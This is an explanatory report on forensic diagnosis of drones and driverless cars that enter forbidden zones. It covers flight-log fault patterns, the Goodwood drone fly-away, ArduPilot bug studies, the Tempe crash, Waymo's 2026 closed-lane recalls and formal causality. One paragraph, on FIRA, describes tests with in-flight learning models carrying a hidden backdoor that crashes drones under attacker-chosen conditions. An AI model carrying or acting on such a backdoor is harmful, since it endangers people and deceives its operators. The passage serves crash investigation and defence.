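| Failing motor | 0.0 s | 1,540 | 1,540 | 0° | 0° | 0.1 m |
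| | 0.4 s | 2,000 | 1,535 | 0° | 1° | 0.1 m |
| | 0.8 s | 2,000 | 1,550 | −6° | 14° | 0.2 m |
| | 1.2 s | 2,000 | 1,570 | −15° | 31° | 0.7 m |
| Gust from the left | 0.0 s | 1,540 | 1,540 | 0° | 0° | 0.1 m |
| | 1.0 s | 1,543 | 1,543 | −8° | −7° | 0.9 m |
| | 2.0 s | 1,565 | 1,566 | −20° | −19° | 2.4 m |
| | 3.0 s | 1,600 | 1,598 | −30° | −30° | 5.0 m |

In the first log, motor 1, at the front right, starts to lose thrust. The controller raises the motor's command to compensate, which keeps the drone almost level for 0.4 seconds. Once the command reaches its maximum of 2,000, the controller can't compensate any further. The tilt error grows from 1 degree to 46, and the drone slides right and falls, crossing the boundary less than a second after the last row. The fault appears first in the motor command, then in the tilt, and then in the position.

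In the second log, the position error grows, but all four motors work equally hard and the actual roll stays within a degree of the desired roll. The drone leans into the wind up to 30 degrees, the limit in its settings, and drifts anyway because the gust is too strong.

A split propeller, a worn motor and a faulty speed controller (the circuit that drives the motor) can all produce a saturated command, so the command alone does not identify the broken part. Some logs also hold measured motor speed and current. A motor that spins very fast on little current has probably lost its propeller.

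Al Islam and colleagues found that experts on drone forums treated a sudden gap between desired and actual roll, pitch or heading as the general sign of mechanical trouble. The experts also looked for a lasting imbalance between the motors, which can come from uneven weight or a twisted motor mount. An imbalance that appears seconds before the drone reaches the boundary is stronger evidence of a failure there than one already present at take-off.

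Other faults have their own typical order.

| Fault | What changes first | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Weak battery | Voltage falls and all motor commands rise together | The drone sinks, often still at the desired tilt |
| Gyroscope or accelerometer | Two sensors of the same kind disagree | The motors correct a movement that never happened |
| Loose or cracked airframe | Vibration rises | Tilt errors, worst at high speed or in turns |
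| Control software | The setpoint departs from the mission, or the drone swings around it with no motor at its limit | Depends on the bug |

These patterns are only guides, and one fault can hide another. For example, a sagging battery leaves less thrust in reserve, so one motor may saturate in an ordinary gust.

### The drone that left Goodwood

The comparison needs a log, and the drone that escaped at Goodwood Aerodrome in southern England on July 4, 2019 did not keep one. The Alauda Airspeeder Mk II was a 95 kg quadcopter, a three-quarter-scale demonstrator for a crewed racing aircraft. According to *Alauda Airspeeder Mk II* (2021), the report by the UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB), about 200 guests were watching the display. The operator had permission to fly up to 67 feet.

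About 65 seconds after take-off, the drone levelled off without a command from the pilot. A colleague beside him tried the kill switch, a separate radio device for stopping the motors, but it had no effect. The drone then climbed for more than four minutes, into controlled airspace where airliners wait to land at Gatwick. When its battery ran down, it fell into a field 40 metres from occupied houses, and nobody was hurt.

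#### Why it climbed

The climb is the best-explained part of the accident. The flight controller was designed to hold the last throttle command and level the drone if the radio link dropped. The pilot had just begun a climbing left turn when the link was lost, so the throttle was above what a level hover needs, and the drone rose at about 2,000 feet a minute. The drone had no satellite positioning, so it had no geofence or return-home function that could have stopped it.

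The operator had chosen this design to give the pilot time to regain the link. The AAIB considered it safer to cut the power automatically as soon as the link failed, because the drone would then have come down inside the display area.

#### Why the kill switch failed

The kill switch opened a relay that fed power to the flight controller. The operator had wired the relay to stay closed when the switch had no power, so a dead switch had no effect on the flight. With the opposite wiring, a dead switch would have stopped the motors. The link was also one-way, so nobody could learn that the switch had failed before trying to use it.

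After the crash, investigators found the relay and a power lead detached from the circuit board. Either detachment would have disabled the switch. When the investigators reattached both parts, the switch worked every time, so the rest of the circuit was sound. The test could not show whether the parts came loose in the air or on impact.

#### What the investigators had to infer

The drone carried two cameras, and the audience and a film crew had recorded the display. A video specialist matched runway markers and other landmarks in the footage with survey data and a satellite image from that day, then calculated the drone's position in each frame. This gave its path during the display to within about 5 metres. The drone had no speed display, and the calculations showed that the pilot had flown it at up to 25 metres per second, against a limit of 11.

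The drone's estimated highest point was 7,867 feet, give or take 750. The controlled airspace began at about 6,500 feet, so even the low end of that range supports the finding that the drone entered it.

The video also helped narrow down the cause because it showed no failure of the motors, propellers or airframe before control was lost, but it could not show what the radio receiver was doing. Investigators found the receiver in several pieces, probably from the impact. The operator had already disconnected wires from the flight controller, and it dismantled the main battery and disposed of the cells before the AAIB could inspect them.

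The AAIB concluded that the drone had lost its control link, probably because of radio interference or a failure of the onboard control system. There was some evidence for each. The transmitter used a frequency that mobile phone networks could also use in Britain, and it was set to 10 milliwatts, a hundredth of the power used on earlier flights in Australia, which would cut the range in open air to roughly a tenth. The control box had come from a second drone that landed hard the day before, and nobody had inspected the box in detail.

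The kill switch used a different frequency from the control link, so interference with that link alone would not explain why both failed. Damage to the box they shared could explain both, which may favour an onboard fault. However, the switch had passed its check before take-off, and nobody had tested its range across the display area. A log of received signal strength might have shown which was the cause, since a gradual fade would suggest a range problem and a sudden stop at full strength would suggest a broken receiver.

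The operator's written account could not replace a log. In its occurrence report, filed 48 days after the crash, the operator said the crew had chosen not to use the kill switch because the drone was over the crowd. The chief pilot later confirmed a different sequence of events, and the operator could not establish where the first version had come from. One of the AAIB's 15 recommendations was that the UK regulator require data recorders on drones flown under this kind of authorisation.

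### When every part works

Drones can also leave their permitted area because of a software mistake, even though every motor and sensor works. Others fly away because the software handles a real failure badly.

In *Avis*, Taylor, Chen and colleagues (2021) studied how often each kind of failure happens in ArduPilot and PX4. They read 394 bug reports that developers resolved between 2016 and 2019. They removed duplicates, reports about development tools and reports too vague to understand, then sorted the remaining 215 bugs by root cause.

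Semantic bugs, in which the program's logic was wrong and no hardware had failed, made up 68% of the bugs. Sensor bugs, in which the program mishandled a sensor failure, made up 20%. Memory errors and other causes accounted for the rest. Ninety percent of semantic bugs had no noticeable effect on the flight. The others included bugs that made the drone drift gradually and unit conversion mistakes that sent it to the wrong place. Either could take a drone into a forbidden zone.

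Sensor bugs were more dangerous. They made up 40% of the bugs that led to crashes, and about a third of the 44 sensor bugs had serious symptoms such as a crash or a fly-away. In one ArduPilot bug, the motion sensors failed just before landing. The software detected the failure and started to fly home by satellite positioning, a reasonable response at normal height. Below 2 metres, satellite height readings were too imprecise for the manoeuvre, and the drone crashed when it could have finished landing.

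The log would show a hardware fault followed by a decision that turned it into an accident, and an investigator who stopped at the failed sensor would miss that decision. The percentages count bugs that somebody reported clearly and developers fixed, so they are not accident rates. The developers' reports and fixes were also the evidence for each root cause.

Taylor and colleagues built a program to find such bugs before they cause an accident. It makes sensors fail in simulated flights, especially when the drone changes flight mode. The program found 10 previously unknown bugs, two of which developers had confirmed by publication. It also found all five known bugs that the researchers had put back into the code, while the leading rival method found none.

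### From a swerve to a line of code

An ordinary flight log contains the setpoints and the drone's response, but not which parts of the program ran. If the logic was wrong, the investigator may know which controller failed first and still have hundreds of thousands of lines of code to search. Kim and colleagues built a tool called MAYDAY to help trace such failures to the responsible code in ArduPilot.

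Before the flight, MAYDAY maps how each control variable depends on the others. It uses the map to find the relevant code and adds logging to about 40% of the program's basic blocks (short runs of instructions with no branches). A shared counter links the new log with the ordinary one.

After an accident, MAYDAY works backwards from the crash and finds the controller that diverged first and stayed wrong. It then compares that controller with the next one in the chain to decide whether the trouble began in the sensor data, a setting, the mission or the program's calculation. It then follows the corrupted value back through the program log and lists the blocks that handled it. A person still has to read those blocks to find the bug.

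#### The turn that went wrong

In one test, a simulated drone picked up a package, and its operator raised a setting called the gain to cope with the weight. The drone flew north normally, then turned east, became unstable and crashed.

The controller multiplies the speed error by the gain to get the desired acceleration. Suppose the new gain is 10 when it should be 1. In steady flight, with an error of 0.05 metres per second, the controller commands 0.5 metres per second squared, which is harmless. At the turn, the eastward speed has to go from zero to 5 metres per second, so the controller commands 50 metres per second squared, about five times the acceleration of gravity.

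MAYDAY traced the instability back 9,329 control cycles to the command that changed the gain. It identified 34 blocks, or 89 lines of code, that contained the bug. The software never checked whether the new gain was within a safe range. Without that trace, an investigator would probably start with the turn, when the earlier change took effect. An attacker could also send such a command, so finding the bug does not show whether the operator made a mistake or somebody exploited it.

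#### A drone that obeyed its target too well

A drone can do the wrong thing even when its desired and actual values agree. In a second case, the operator slowed a drone from 2 metres per second to 15 centimetres per second to film a site, and it then did not respond to any command to speed up. Its actual speed matched its desired speed throughout, but the desired speed no longer matched the operator's commands.

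The program should have refused any speed limit below 20 centimetres per second, but it mistakenly checked the current limit instead of the new one. It therefore accepted the low limit and then refused all later changes. A drone stuck like this takes 13 times as long to cross an area and could still be there when a temporary restriction begins. MAYDAY narrowed the search for the error to 44 lines of code.

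#### Results and cost

Kim and colleagues tested MAYDAY on 10 simulated accidents. They knew the true cause of each because they had deliberately triggered real ArduPilot bugs. The code that MAYDAY picked out contained the bug every time and ranged from 22 to 137 lines. An analysis using only the ordinary log and the source code left more than 4,000 blocks to inspect, compared with at most 50 for MAYDAY. Two general bug-finding programs, Cppcheck and Coverity, detected none of the 10 bugs.

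The researchers measured the overhead of the extra logging on a real quadcopter. The extra log grew at 717 kilobytes a second, about 47 times as fast as ArduPilot's own log, but a 30-minute flight needed only 1.3 gigabytes. The logging took 7.6% of the time available in each control cycle, and no task missed its deadline.

The larger obstacle is that someone with the source code must add the logging before the accident, which excludes most consumer drones unless the manufacturer does it. MAYDAY also requires an intact log and does not diagnose broken parts or false satellite signals. Its 10 tests cover the kind of fault it was built for, so its perfect score does not show how well it would do on an accident of unknown type. Flying the simulated route again with the old gain would further test the finding.

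### Automatic diagnosis

Newer tools are meant to diagnose a flight from its log with less human reading. This would help because a five-minute PX4 flight can produce over 30 megabytes of data, as Saffo and colleagues note. To judge a tool's accuracy, one has to know how the correct diagnosis was established.

Al Islam and colleagues used drone logs that experts had diagnosed in forum discussions. They marked the faulty stretch in each log, then trained neural networks to recognise five kinds of failure. The networks trained on forum logs did better than those based on the official documentation alone. However, forum experts can be wrong, and nobody had independently inspected most of these drones.

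#### Reading the warnings

In *DroPTC*, Silalahi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) analyse the text messages in decrypted logs from the phone that controlled the drone. Their program splits each message into sentences, then uses a language model trained to represent the meaning of text to label each sentence as normal or as one of six types of problem: hardware, software, communication, breach of regulations, breach of settings, or surroundings. It highlights the words that most affected each label so that an examiner can check the result.

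The researchers tested the program on recordings of flights in which they had deliberately caused problems, so that the causes were known. They report that it outperformed the methods they compared it with. But a correctly sorted warning can still mislead. In the forum case where a bad power supply caused warnings about satellites, height and a gyroscope, accurate labels for each message would have pointed away from the cause.

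#### Language models that read the log

Other researchers have given language models the flight data as well. *LLM-Agents Driven Automated Simulation Testing and Analysis of small Uncrewed Aerial Systems* (2025; *LLM-Agents* for short) tested a model with 14 billion parameters on seven simulated PX4 flights. The researchers had injected one sensor failure into each flight, such as a sudden loss of GPS, so they knew the cause for certain. With only seven logs, though, one wrong answer changes the score by 14 percentage points.

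#### Models that learn in flight

Some drones carry a machine-learning model that keeps updating during the flight, so the version running at the time of a crash may exist only in the wreck. *FIRA* (Huang, Oygenblik and colleagues, 2026) sends the updates to the ground during the flight, along with other flight data, and uses them after a crash to determine whether the model caused it.

In tests on 48 PX4 and ArduPilot crashes, FIRA correctly identified the model as the cause in 46 (95.8%). The cause was known because the tests used models with a hidden backdoor, which makes a model misbehave under conditions that an attacker chooses. Since the tampered model caused all 48 crashes, the result does not show how often FIRA would wrongly identify a healthy model as the cause when a motor had failed.

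## How a driverless car comes to enter a closed road

A driverless car can enter a closed road even when all its sensors and brakes work, if its software misreads the scene or chooses the wrong response. To find out which happened, an analyst searches the operator's full log for the first stage that produced a wrong output from a correct input.

### What each stage leaves in the log

The automated driving system (ADS) repeats the same chain of calculations many times a second, and a full log records the result of each step.

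| Stage | What the log holds | What to check at a closed road |
|---|---|---|
| Raw sensors | Camera images, laser and radar returns | Whether the signs and cones were visible, and from how far |
| Detected objects | Position, size, speed and label of each object, often with a confidence score | Whether the cones and signs are in the list under the right labels |
| Predictions | Where each road user will probably go next | Whether the software expected nearby traffic to merge, stop or carry on |
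| Map | Lanes, ramps and known closures | Whether the map showed the road as open |
| Candidate paths | The paths the planner compared, with a score for each | Whether any of them stayed out of the closure |
| Chosen path | The path that went to the steering and brakes | Why it scored best |

The analyst also needs evidence from outside the software to compare with these entries. People can label the saved images by hand, and the road agency's records may show when the crew put out its cones. Messages to and from remote assistance belong on the same timeline.

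Suppose a car approaches a coned-off lane at 30 metres per second. Braking gently, at 3 metres per second squared, it needs 150 metres to stop. At that distance, a cone 0.9 metres tall is about 14 pixels high in a camera that spreads 2,000 pixels over 50 degrees. If people can pick out the cones in those images, the sensors were adequate. If glare hid the cones until the car was 60 metres away, the car would have needed 64 metres to stop even when braking at 7 metres per second squared, and the analyst should ask why it was going so fast in poor visibility.

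The software has to infer a closure from a row of cones, so it can record every cone correctly in its object list and still treat the lane behind them as open. The car's path can help show whether this happened. To pass between cones 17 metres apart at 25 metres per second, a car 2 metres wide has to move sideways at about 3 metres per second, roughly three times as fast as in an ordinary lane change. If it did that without touching a cone, the software probably detected the cones and steered around them but didn't recognise that they closed the lane. If the images show the car knocking cones away, the software may not have detected them correctly.

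### The Tempe timeline

The NTSB's reconstruction of a 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, is the historical model for this kind of analysis. An Uber test car with a safety driver on board struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking a bicycle across a dark road.

The car's radar detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact. At 44 mph the car was about 110 metres away, several times the distance it needed for an emergency stop. Over the next four seconds the software switched, sometimes back and forth, between labelling her a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time the label changed, it discarded her earlier positions, so it often predicted that she would stay still or continue along the next lane. It did not calculate that she was in the car's way until 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had designed the system to delay braking for a second to guard against false alarms,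 so the car began to slow with 0.2 seconds left.

The sensors worked, but the software first mislabeled what they detected, which made its predictions wrong, and the one-second delay then used up most of the remaining time. The NTSB nevertheless found that the probable cause was the safety driver's failure to watch the road, because the driver had been looking at a phone. Finding the first stage that failed therefore does not settle what investigators will call the cause.

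Software can also lose track of a closure it has already obeyed. After a collision, Waymo filed a recall on November 19, 2026, over how its cars handle police officers directing traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the car had followed an officer's directions, but something then briefly blocked the officer from view. If the software dropped the instruction when it lost sight of the officer, the log would show a correct decision reversed a moment later.

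### Detecting water and driving on

In April 2026, an empty Waymo car on a road with a 40 mph limit came to a flooded section that it could not safely cross, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The car detected "potentially untraversable flood water", slowed down and drove on. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles because they might slow but not stop for flooded sections on faster roads.

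A flooded road is not always legally closed, but Waymo tightened its map and weather limits the same day, which made high-risk roads forbidden zones for its fleet.

According to the filing, the car detected the water but responded wrongly. The word "potentially" suggests, though, that the software was unsure. Slowing down makes sense when a car cannot tell whether an object ahead is a plastic bag or a rock, because a closer look may settle it. A closer look at muddy water does not reveal its depth, so the car should have stopped while it was still unsure.

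Waymo's Safety Board decided on the flood recall four days after the event. It took three weeks to decide on the recall that followed the May construction-zone entries, and asked for more information during that time. The flood decision may have been faster partly because the log left less doubt about which stage had failed. The repair was harder, though. The first filing contained no final remedy, and NHTSA told Waymo to submit an amended report describing one.

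### Ramp signs in Phoenix, cones in the Bay Area

Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes or ramps in several episodes during 2026.

| Date | What happened | Waymo's stated explanation | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 11 and 19 | Six cars passed ramp-closure signs in Phoenix | The cars did not recognise the signs | Freeway limits until Waymo had better information on closures |
| May 18 | Seven cars drove between cones in the San Francisco Bay Area | Priority to avoiding other hazards "and/or" not recognising the zone | Freeway pause, then new software from June 16 |
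| October 1 to November 6 | Eight closed-lane incidents | Poor recognition and avoidance of closed lanes | Update on November 6 |
| November 9 | Three cars entered coned-off lanes | The same | Freeway pause, with the remedy still in development |

The filing with NHTSA gives a single mechanism for the Phoenix entries and describes the construction zones as "pre-planned". Somebody therefore knew about them in advance, and a map showing the closures could have kept the cars out even if their software didn't recognize any signs. The first car entered on April 11 and five more on April 19, but Waymo's Field Safety Committee did not begin its review until April 20. A review after the first entry might have prevented the other five.

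The May entries needed a different explanation. These cars drove between cones that closed an adjacent lane, and the filing gives two mechanisms. If the software failed to recognise the zone, the planner treated the closed lane as an ordinary one. If the software gave the wrong priority to other hazards, it may have recognised the zone and entered anyway to avoid something it scored as worse, such as a merging truck.

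A little outside evidence supports the second mechanism. The Washington Times (2026) quotes Elliot Slade, a passenger in one of the Bay Area cars, who said it "started freaking out as we got closer to the merge". That fits a planner reacting to lanes and traffic coming together. But this is only one passenger's impression, and an abrupt manoeuvre could also come from software that kept changing its estimate of where the lanes were.

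Seven cars running the same software made the same kind of entry on one day, which points to a common weakness in the software or the map. The cause was almost certainly not a broken camera in each car.

### How both mechanisms can be true

One decision can involve both mechanisms, as the filing's "and/or" allows. Suppose a truck starts to merge into a car's lane beside a row of cones. The car's planner compares two paths and picks the one with the lower score. Braking hard scores 60 because of the risk of being hit from behind. Entering the coned-off lane scores a penalty of 100 times the software's estimate of the probability that the lane is closed.

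| Version | Braking hard | Entering the lane | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| As it happened | 60 | 0.4 × 100 = 40 | Enters |
| Better recognition | 60 | 0.9 × 100 = 90 | Brakes |
| Higher penalty | 60 | 0.4 × 200 = 80 | Brakes |

The software underestimated the chance of a closure, which is a recognition failure. It also accepted a 40% chance of driving among road workers to avoid a hard stop, which is a bad priority. Correcting either would have kept the car out. Real planners weigh many more factors, and Waymo has not published how its own planner weighs them. Still, the invented scores show why engineers might write "and/or" even when the log contains both numbers. The phrase could also cover a mixed group, where some of the seven cars missed the zone and others recognised it.

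Waymo's repair did not separate the two either. In the first version of the filing, dated June 17, Waymo promised software that would avoid construction zones and detect when the car was inside one, along with unspecified operational protocols. The July 2 version describes better recognition, a higher priority for construction zones over other hazards, and lower speed when the car detects that it may be in one. It also mentions operational changes to prevent entries into pre-planned zones and more scope for remote assistance once a car is inside. Making all these changes at once was the right choice for the workers on the road, but it meant that even if the entries had stopped for good, nobody could have told from that which change had worked.

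NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026), the regulator's letter acknowledging the recall, describes what the cars might do but not why, and includes neither mechanism.

### The entries after the repair

By June 29, four days after Waymo began returning to freeways, every car capable of driverless operation had the new software. The cars began entering closed roads again in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) lists eight incidents between October 1 and November 6 and three more on November 9, with no reported collisions or injuries.

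The best-known entry involved three cars in a construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. Accounts disagree about its date. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, gives November 5. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, published on November 17, puts it in the previous week, which fits the three cars that the recall documents place on November 9. The later date is more likely. The date matters to the diagnosis because Waymo updated its software on November 6. An entry on either date would show that the June repair had failed, but only an entry on November 9 would show that the newest update had failed too.

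According to the recall notice quoted in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026), that update was meant to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes". The word "exposure" suggests that the update kept cars away from known closures and did little to improve how they recognised cones. If so, the three entries three days later would mostly show that the information about closures was incomplete.

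When California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways on November 11, it also cited an incident on Interstate 280. A Waymo car had tried to pass highway patrol vehicles during a traffic break, in which police drive across the lanes to hold back the traffic behind them. No cones or map entry mark such a closure. A log could show that the car detected all the patrol vehicles correctly but mispredicted what they were doing.

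Waymo then stopped driverless freeway rides nationwide, and on November 19 it filed recall 26E086 for 4,488 vehicles. The interim remedy is to keep the cars off freeways. To return to California freeways, Waymo must give the department sufficient evidence that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles, according to ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026).

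### What the recurrence says about the first diagnosis

The department treats the new entries as repeats of the earlier ones. Its spokesperson told KQED that they happened after the restrictions and corrective actions that followed May 18. Repeated entries are enough reason to stop the cars, but they do not show that the June diagnosis was wrong.

The wording of the November recall suggests that the earlier diagnosis was incomplete. Wilkins quotes the problem as "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid closed lane[s]", attributing the phrase to the department but linking to the recall filing. This description still mentions recognition but omits the avoidance of other hazards, which the June description listed first. The June update may have corrected the car's priorities but left its recognition too weak. The missing phrase is only modest evidence of this, though, because lawyers review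 recall language.

The June diagnosis could also have been right but the repair incomplete. If engineers tested the new software on 300 recorded closures with no entries, they could rule out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above about 1%. At a 1% rate, a fleet that passes 100 closures a night would still average one entry a night. Waymo has not said how many closures it tested or how many its cars pass.

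The later entries may instead have had a new cause. The eight incidents up to November 6 happened within 37 days. At that rate, about 21 would have happened in the 98 days from June 25 to September 30, but the published accounts of the recall list none. If the list is complete, something probably changed around the start of October, such as a software release, the number of cars on freeways or the amount of night-time roadwork. But Waymo may simply have started counting on October 1, and the estimate of 21 is rough because entries come in clusters.

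The June recall covered only the fifth generation of Waymo's system, while the November recall covers the fifth and sixth. If some of the autumn entries involved sixth-generation cars, the June recall did not cover those cars.

The school bus violations in Austin show that the same behaviour can recur for a different reason. Claims Journal reports that NHTSA has opened a query into whether Waymo's 2025 school bus update failed, and that most of the violations it is examining happened after Waymo said the update was in place. At least one of the later violations, in January 2026, involved a wrong answer from a remote assistant.

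The most likely explanation for the freeway entries is that the recognition problem was not fully fixed. Less than six months after the May entries, the cars again drove into lanes that crews had marked with cones, and the November filing again refers to recognition. Someone with the logs could test this explanation by running the stage-by-stage analysis on all eleven cases. If the closure estimate was low each time, as it may have been in May, the recognition problem remained. If the estimate was high and the planner still sent the car in, the June change to the priorities did not work or a later release undid it. The current freeway pause cannot show which explanation is correct, because it prevents entries whatever their cause.

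### When the log has the output but not the reason

Suppose the analysis ends at a closure estimate of 0.4 when it should have been close to 1. If a person had written the rule that produced the estimate, an analyst could find the faulty line, much as MAYDAY narrowed a drone crash to 89 lines of ArduPilot code. But in a driverless car the estimate usually comes from a neural network, a program that learns its behaviour from examples. The network calculates the estimate using millions of numerical weights set during training, and no single weight stands for "cones at night" or "lane closed".

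The operator could reproduce the 0.4 estimate from the saved images and the exact version of the network. The analyst could then alter the images and see how the estimate changes. If removing a truck beside the cones raised it to 0.8, the truck probably contributed to the error. This would not explain why the network had learned to respond that way. The training examples might have contained few closures with heavy traffic, or many in which a truck beside cones meant that the lane was open. Finding out requires the training data, which an accident investigator would normally have to get from the company.

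A company can train one network to go straight from camera images to a path, with no list of objects in between. The log then contains the images and the path, but no separate stages for an analyst to compare. The analyst therefore cannot use such a comparison to tell whether the network failed to recognize the closure or recognized it and gave it too little priority. Engineers can train the network to report objects as well, but the reports may not match what determined the path.

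Waymo left the field for the cause of the defect blank on the federal recall form in its flood filing and in both the June and July versions of its construction-zone filing. Legal caution could explain this as easily as ignorance, since the defect description on the same form already gives the two mechanisms. By July Waymo had also deployed its repair, so its engineers must have had a working theory of what went wrong, based on logs the public has not seen.

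## From timeline to cause

A timeline shows what happened before the crossing, but most of those events had no effect on it. A drone that logs 50 records a second writes 30,000 in ten minutes of flight. The order of events lets an investigator rule out anything that happened after the crossing, but to establish a cause, the investigator has to show that the crossing depended on it.

An event logged just before a vehicle enters a forbidden zone may not have caused the entry. Suppose a low-battery warning sounds four seconds before a drone drifts over an airport fence. The weak battery may have left the motors unable to hold position. Alternatively, a strong wind may have both drained the battery and pushed the drone over the fence. A fresh battery would then have prevented the warning but not the entry.

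### From log entries to arrows

Kacianka and colleagues proposed an accountability model in 2016 for writing down such dependence. It combines the log with two sets of laws. The system model contains rules about the machine, such as that their drone hovers when it receives no command. The world model contains rules that apply to everything, such as gravity, and can include a database of restricted airspace. Factors that nobody knows about or thought of go into the "background", which can link two events that did not cause each other, as the wind does in the battery example.

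The investigator draws a node for every fact in the log. A solid arrow joins two facts if the log shows that one led to the other, such as when an entry identifies the component that issued a command. A dashed arrow marks a link that should exist according to the laws of the system or the world.

Their two short logs of a drone in restricted airspace differ in only one line, which repeats until the drone is inside.

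| Step | Log with repeated commands | Log with a single command |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Take-off command, engines at full throttle | The same |
| 3 | No command, drone hovers | The same |
| 4–5 | "Go left" command, drone moves left | The same |
| 6 | "Go left" command | No command |
| 7 | Drone keeps going left | Drone keeps going left |

When the log contains repeated commands, an arrow connects each command to the movement that follows it. If there is only one command, the system model predicts a hover at step 7, but the log contains no hover, which points to a fault.

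The result depends on the laws used to draw the arrows, and the example contains an error. In both short logs, the drone speeds up its left engine to go left, which would tilt a real quadcopter to the right. In the paper's longer log, the left engine correctly slows down. An investigator who drew arrows from the wrong rule would find a fault in a drone that was working properly.

Kacianka and colleagues did not formalise the last step, getting from the graph to a cause. Their informal method is to follow the arrows back to their origin, but both graphs begin with the pilot's take-off command, so the pilot is a root cause in both. The same would be true of every flight, so this result doesn't explain what happened in any particular one. They were unsure whether software could ever do the whole job, and aimed for a list of candidate causes and suspects for a person to judge.

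The later paper *From Checking to Inference* (2020) fills part of the gap by turning the search for causes into an optimisation problem, for graphs in which every fact is either true or false. It separates checking a suspected cause from the harder task of finding one when there is no candidate to check.

Drawing the graph remains the bottleneck, because experts usually do it by hand. *Building causal models for finding actual causes of unmanned aerial vehicle failures* (Zibaei and Borth, 2024) describes software that extracts cause-and-effect phrases from online texts about drones and merges them into a graph. Because these texts are about drones in general, an investigator would still have to check the graph against the specific drone. Kacianka suggests using the same model before and after an incident, since a graph drawn at the design stage also shows which data the machine needs to log.

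### When two causes are each enough

Courts commonly use the but-for test, under which A caused B if B would not have happened without A. The test works for the log with repeated commands but fails when either of two causes would have been enough on its own, as with DJI's disabled warnings and the pilot's offline tablet in the New York case.

The problem has two versions. *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality* (2026) illustrates one with two arsonists who each drop a lit match in a forest. Either match alone would have burned it down, so neither passes the test. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) discusses the other, in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's hits it first. Without her throw, Billy's rock would have broken the bottle, yet everyone agrees that Suzy broke it.

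Halpern's definition has three conditions. A fact, or a set of facts, is an actual cause of an outcome if:

1. The facts and the outcome both happened.
2. Changing the facts, while holding some others (possibly none) exactly as they really were, prevents the outcome.
3. No smaller part of the set meets the first two conditions.

In symbols, the second condition is [*X* ← *x*′, *W* ← *w*] ¬φ, which means that if the facts *X* took a different value *x*′ while the other facts *W* kept their actual value *w*, the outcome φ would not happen. The third condition excludes irrelevant facts. Without it, dropping a cigarette and sneezing would together count as a cause of a fire. Under earlier versions of the definition, an investigator could set the other facts to values they never had, which led to some odd verdicts.

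#### A wrong position and a command

Suppose a drone is holding position 150 metres south of a forbidden zone, with no geofence loaded. For three minutes, false satellite signals shift its calculated position south at 1.1 metres per second, so the flight controller flies it north at that speed. Over the same three minutes, the pilot holds the stick slightly forward, which adds 1 metre per second. The drone travels 378 metres and ends up 228 metres inside the zone.

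The drone would have gone 180 metres without the false signals and 198 metres without the command, and entered the zone in both cases, so neither factor passes the but-for test. Neither alone meets Halpern's second condition either, because the drone still enters if the other factor is unchanged. If both change, the drone stays 150 metres outside. The actual cause is therefore the pair, and each factor is part of it. *Causal Analysis of Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Continuous Inputs* (2026) calls such parts causes, which is closer to how people speak. By the same reasoning, the disabled function and the offline tablet together caused the missing warning in New York.

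The same two facts give different answers if the circumstances change.

| Circumstances | Without the false position | Without the command | Actual cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each moves the drone more than 150 metres | Enters | Enters | The two together |
| Each moves the drone only 100 metres | Stays out | Stays out | Each of them |
| The pilot flies in a manual mode that ignores the calculated position | Enters | Enters later | The command |

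In the manual-mode case, the false position did not move the drone, although it would have if the pilot had left the drone holding position. To test the pilot's command, the investigator removes it while still assuming that the false position did not move the drone. The drone then stays out of the zone, so the command is a cause. Removing the false position changes nothing, whatever else the investigator holds fixed, so the false position, like Billy's rock, is not a cause.

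The answer also depends on how the investigator words the outcome. In the original example, the drone crosses the boundary after 71 seconds. It would have crossed after 136 seconds with the false signals alone and after 150 with the command alone, so neither is a but-for cause of the entry itself. But if an airliner passed at 75 seconds, both are but-for causes of the drone being in its way, because removing either one would have kept the drone outside the boundary at that moment.

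#### Choosing among the causes

A definition of cause can still leave many candidates, and people narrow them down by asking who broke a rule. *Expressing Accountability Patterns using Structural Causal Models* (Kacianka, Ibrahim and Pretschner, 2020) describes experiments about plants that died after a gardener used the wrong fertiliser. Participants mostly blamed the gardener, who had ignored instructions, rather than the fertiliser. The paper also warns that building a causal model is highly subjective and that any conclusion holds only relative to the model.

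The Tempe crash also had many possible causes, including the changing labels, the delayed braking, the safety driver's phone, and Uber's decision to disable the car's own collision avoidance because it interfered with the computer control. Any of these might pass the but-for test. When the NTSB chose the driver's inattention, it was partly judging whose job it was to prevent the crash.

### Weighing rival explanations

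These definitions assume that the investigator already knows the facts. More often, several explanations are possible, and the investigator has to work out which one the records support. Before reading the records, it helps to write down what each one should contain under each explanation. The table lists these predictions for a drone that was hovering outside an airport and then crossed the fence.

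| Explanation | Control station's log | Drone's commands and mode | Innovations | Desired and actual motion | Logged track and radar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot steered it in | Command sent | Same command received | Small | Agree | Agree |
| Injected command | Nothing sent | Command received | Small | Agree | Agree |
| Return-home failsafe | Nothing sent | Return mode, with a failsafe as the reason | Small | Agree | Agree |
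| Slow false position | Nothing sent | Still holding position | Small | Agree | Disagree |
| Motor failure | Nothing sent | Still holding position | Small at first | Disagree | Agree |

The innovations (the gaps between measured and predicted position) are small in all five rows, so they cannot help the investigator choose among them. Of these records, only radar reveals a false position that drifts slowly.

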